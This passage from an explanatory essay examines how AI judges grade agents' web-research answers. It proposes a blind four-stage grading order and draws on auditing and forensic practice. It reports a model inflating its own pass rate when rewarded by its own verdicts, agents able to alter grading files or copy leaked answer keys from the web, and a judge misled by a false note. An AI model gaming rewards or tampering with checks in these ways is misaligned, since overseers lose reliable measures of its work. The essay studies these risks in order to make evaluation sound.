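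*GAUGE* (2026) measured this bias by comparing a Claude Opus 4.8 judge with a GPT-5.5 judge. Because one judge may be stricter overall, the paper subtracts the difference between their scores for other agents from the difference for Claude agents. Opus 4.8 favoured the Claude agents by 0.75 points on a seven-point scale. The judges still ranked the agents in nearly the same order, so the bias would matter less for choosing between agents than for checking whether an agent meets a minimum score.

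Both studies graded conversations, where style matters. The answer to the pie-menu question is a title, so a judge has little style to recognise until it reads the log. For short factual answers, shared mistakes between models are a better reason to use a different model as the judge, although switching to another family only partly solves that problem. Having the judge re-derive the answer doesn't by itself change either problem, because a model from any family can do it.

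A judge has an interest in the verdict if something rewards it for one outcome. In an extreme example from Zhou, a model learned from its own verdicts on its own answers. The share of answers it passed rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were right stayed at about 20%. This inflation did not appear in a comparison run where the reward depended on the correct answers. When the judge had to solve each problem blind before grading, it passed none of about 380 wrong answers over the course of training. Solving the problems therefore didn't create a conflict of interest here, and solving them blind prevented most of the harm from the existing conflict.

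A company that publishes its own agent's scores gains from a lenient judge, however the judge works. Outsiders can guard against this conflict of interest by running the evaluation themselves.

### Separate workspaces and a shared web

An agent that can reach the grading files could change the result, whether or not it intends to cheat. Three precautions cover most of this risk:

- Start the judge in a fresh environment, without files, browser sessions or memory from the agent's run.
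- Keep the grading criteria, and any reference answer, where the agent can't read them.
- Give the judge a read-only copy of the agent's output.

The judge also needs to know that it is looking at a copy. In one run that Brown and colleagues describe, an agent had correctly sorted nine files in a backup folder, which was the folder under evaluation. After reading the false note, the judge confirmed that the files were in the right places, but then decided that the real check must apply to some other, original folder and failed the run.

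A judge that re-derives the answer can work in a fresh environment as easily as any other judge, but on the web it can't avoid the pages that the agent used. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for leaked answers in the searches of agents taking six medical tests. On MedMCQA, an older test, Tongyi DeepResearch found pages containing both the question and its answer for nearly a quarter of the questions. On MedQA, another older test, Gemini Deep Research visited such pages for 60 of 100 sampled questions. Tongyi got 97.5% of the MedMCQA questions right when it found the answer this way, compared with 90.2% when its search results contained no links to test material. Some of that difference may be because the leaked questions were easier.

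A judge that finds a leaked answer key will give the right verdict if the key is correct. But if the agent copied its answer from the same page, their agreement shows only that they used the same source, and an error in the key would go undetected. A judge might also find the agent's own answer, if someone has already posted it online, and count it as a second source.

For benchmarks, Wang and colleagues recommend isolated test environments, open search records, and private or newly generated questions. A question asked for the first time has no answer key online, but the judge could still compare the pages it visited with those the agent visited after both have finished. If both answers depend on the same page, the judge should give their agreement little weight.

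### What a judge can lose by solving

There is still good reason to keep the judge out of the agent's role. A judge with its own answer may favor it. Lee and colleagues saw something similar when they gave judges wrong reference answers, and many of the judges graded from memory instead. The effect was stronger when the wrong reference was a famous person's name.

*Task Matters* (2025) suggests that the most advanced models may be worse in this respect, based on how GPT-5.2 handled conflicting information in other tasks. The direct test by Lee and colleagues seems to be better evidence, and it barely affected GPT-5. But a judge that has just spent an hour researching an answer might defend it more than one that only remembers something.

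*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examines why judges reject correct answers. They typically did so after substantial reasoning, for example by working out a slightly wrong rule for a puzzle and then failing a correct answer that broke it. Judges passed wrong answers because they did too little work, and this error was the more common one in every pairing of models that the paper tested. Making a judge solve the task should therefore reduce false passes, but it risks causing more false fails.

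A judge that solves the task itself may also reject valid answers that differ from its own. In *SLMJury* (2026), judges sometimes marked correct solutions to competition maths problems wrong because of unusual notation or an unfamiliar method. The problem is worse for tasks with many right answers. If the task is to choose five pieces of furniture within a budget, comparing the agent's list with the judge's own shows almost nothing about whether the agent's list is acceptable.

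These objections mainly concern how a judge uses its own answer. They apply to a judge that fails every answer that differs from its own, but much less to one that investigates when the two differ. For tasks like the furniture list, the judge should write down the requirements in advance instead of a single solution.

The objection about access is harder to answer. A judge may need only to read a page or a file to check a claim, but to repeat the whole task it needs the same access the agent needed, which might include a login, a paid database or permission to change files. Each of these makes it harder to isolate the judge, and some tasks, such as booking a flight, can't sensibly be done twice. This is less of a problem for web research, which mostly involves only reading.

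### How auditors and forensic examiners handle it

Auditors face a similar problem when a company's accounts include an estimate, such as the value of an asset with no market price. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets standards for auditing listed companies in the United States. Under PCAOB's *AS 2501*, an auditor can use any of three approaches, alone or in combination:

- test the process the company used to reach its estimate;
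- develop an independent estimate and compare the two;
- examine later events, such as a sale of the asset.

Testing the process is like checking an agent's log and sources, and making an independent estimate is like re-deriving its answer. Later events seldom help with the pie-menu question, but they would show whether an agent's forecast was right.

Independence rules bar audit firms from auditing their own work, such as books they kept for a client. But an auditor who makes a second estimate to test the company's figure hasn't prepared the accounts. By the same reasoning, a judge that works out the answer itself isn't grading its own work, because the answer under review came from the agent. The Auto-Eval Judge came closer to grading its own work when it used Magentic-One to check Magentic-One's answers.

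When auditors develop their own estimate, the PCAOB expects them to consider the company's process and main assumptions so that they don't overlook a relevant factor. They also have to test any company data or assumptions they reuse. An estimate may have no single correct value, so the auditor can set a range, as long as it includes only reasonable outcomes. A judge could similarly record two answers to the pie-menu question, one that counts workshop abstracts as papers and one that doesn't.

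Forensic examiners have more reason to work blind, because knowing about a suspect can influence how they interpret an unclear trace. Some laboratories therefore reveal case information in stages, a practice called linear sequential unmasking. A fingerprint examiner studies the print from the crime scene and records its features before seeing the suspect's print. The examiner must document any later change to that record and is not told irrelevant facts, such as a confession. For an AI judge, the question is like the print from the scene, and the agent's answer is like the suspect's print. A reviewer's note claiming that the agent failed is like the confession.

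### The pie-menu question in four stages

A judge could grade the pie-menu question in a similar order:

1. Solve blind. The judge receives only the question and starts with a fresh browser. It finds the 2015 paper, works out which author had published before and looks for that author's first paper. It then writes down its answer, its sources and what it counted as a paper, and the system locks this record.
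2. See the answer. The judge receives the agent's title, without the log, and decides whether the two titles refer to the same paper.
3. Check the hops in dispute. If the titles differ, the judge looks up the agent's paper. If both papers are by the same author, only their dates matter. If they are by different authors, the judge goes back to the question of who had published before 2015. If the titles match, it makes one more search for an older paper, because both may have relied on the same incomplete list.
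4. Open the log last. The judge records a provisional verdict and then looks in the log for sources it missed and for signs that the agent guessed. It changes the verdict only if it can open a source that justifies the change.

In the last stage, the judge recovers the agent's useful leads, which it would miss if it never opened the log. The log is also easier to use at this stage, because a judge that already knows which hop is in dispute can go straight to that part. In *Inference-Time Scaling of Verification*, logs averaged 8.2 million tokens, far more than any model could read at once, so the judge had to work from a summary.

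The evidence for the four stages is uneven:

| Stage | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Solve blind | Zhou found a very large benefit on school maths, a smaller one on programming, and harm when the judge was too weak |
| See the answer | The same maths experiments included this comparison, but numbers are easier to match than titles |
| Check the hops in dispute | *Inference-Time Scaling of Verification* tested narrow questions about doubtful claims on web research, but chose them from a summary of the log |
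| Open the log last | Brown and colleagues provide indirect evidence, from a reviewer's note that the judge saw at the start |

None of these studies ran the whole sequence on web research. A direct test would be simple but expensive. Researchers could give one judge the same set of GAIA answers in two separate sessions, showing it the log at the start of one and at the end of the other. They could then use GAIA's reference answers to check which order produced fewer false passes and whether that order also produced more false fails.
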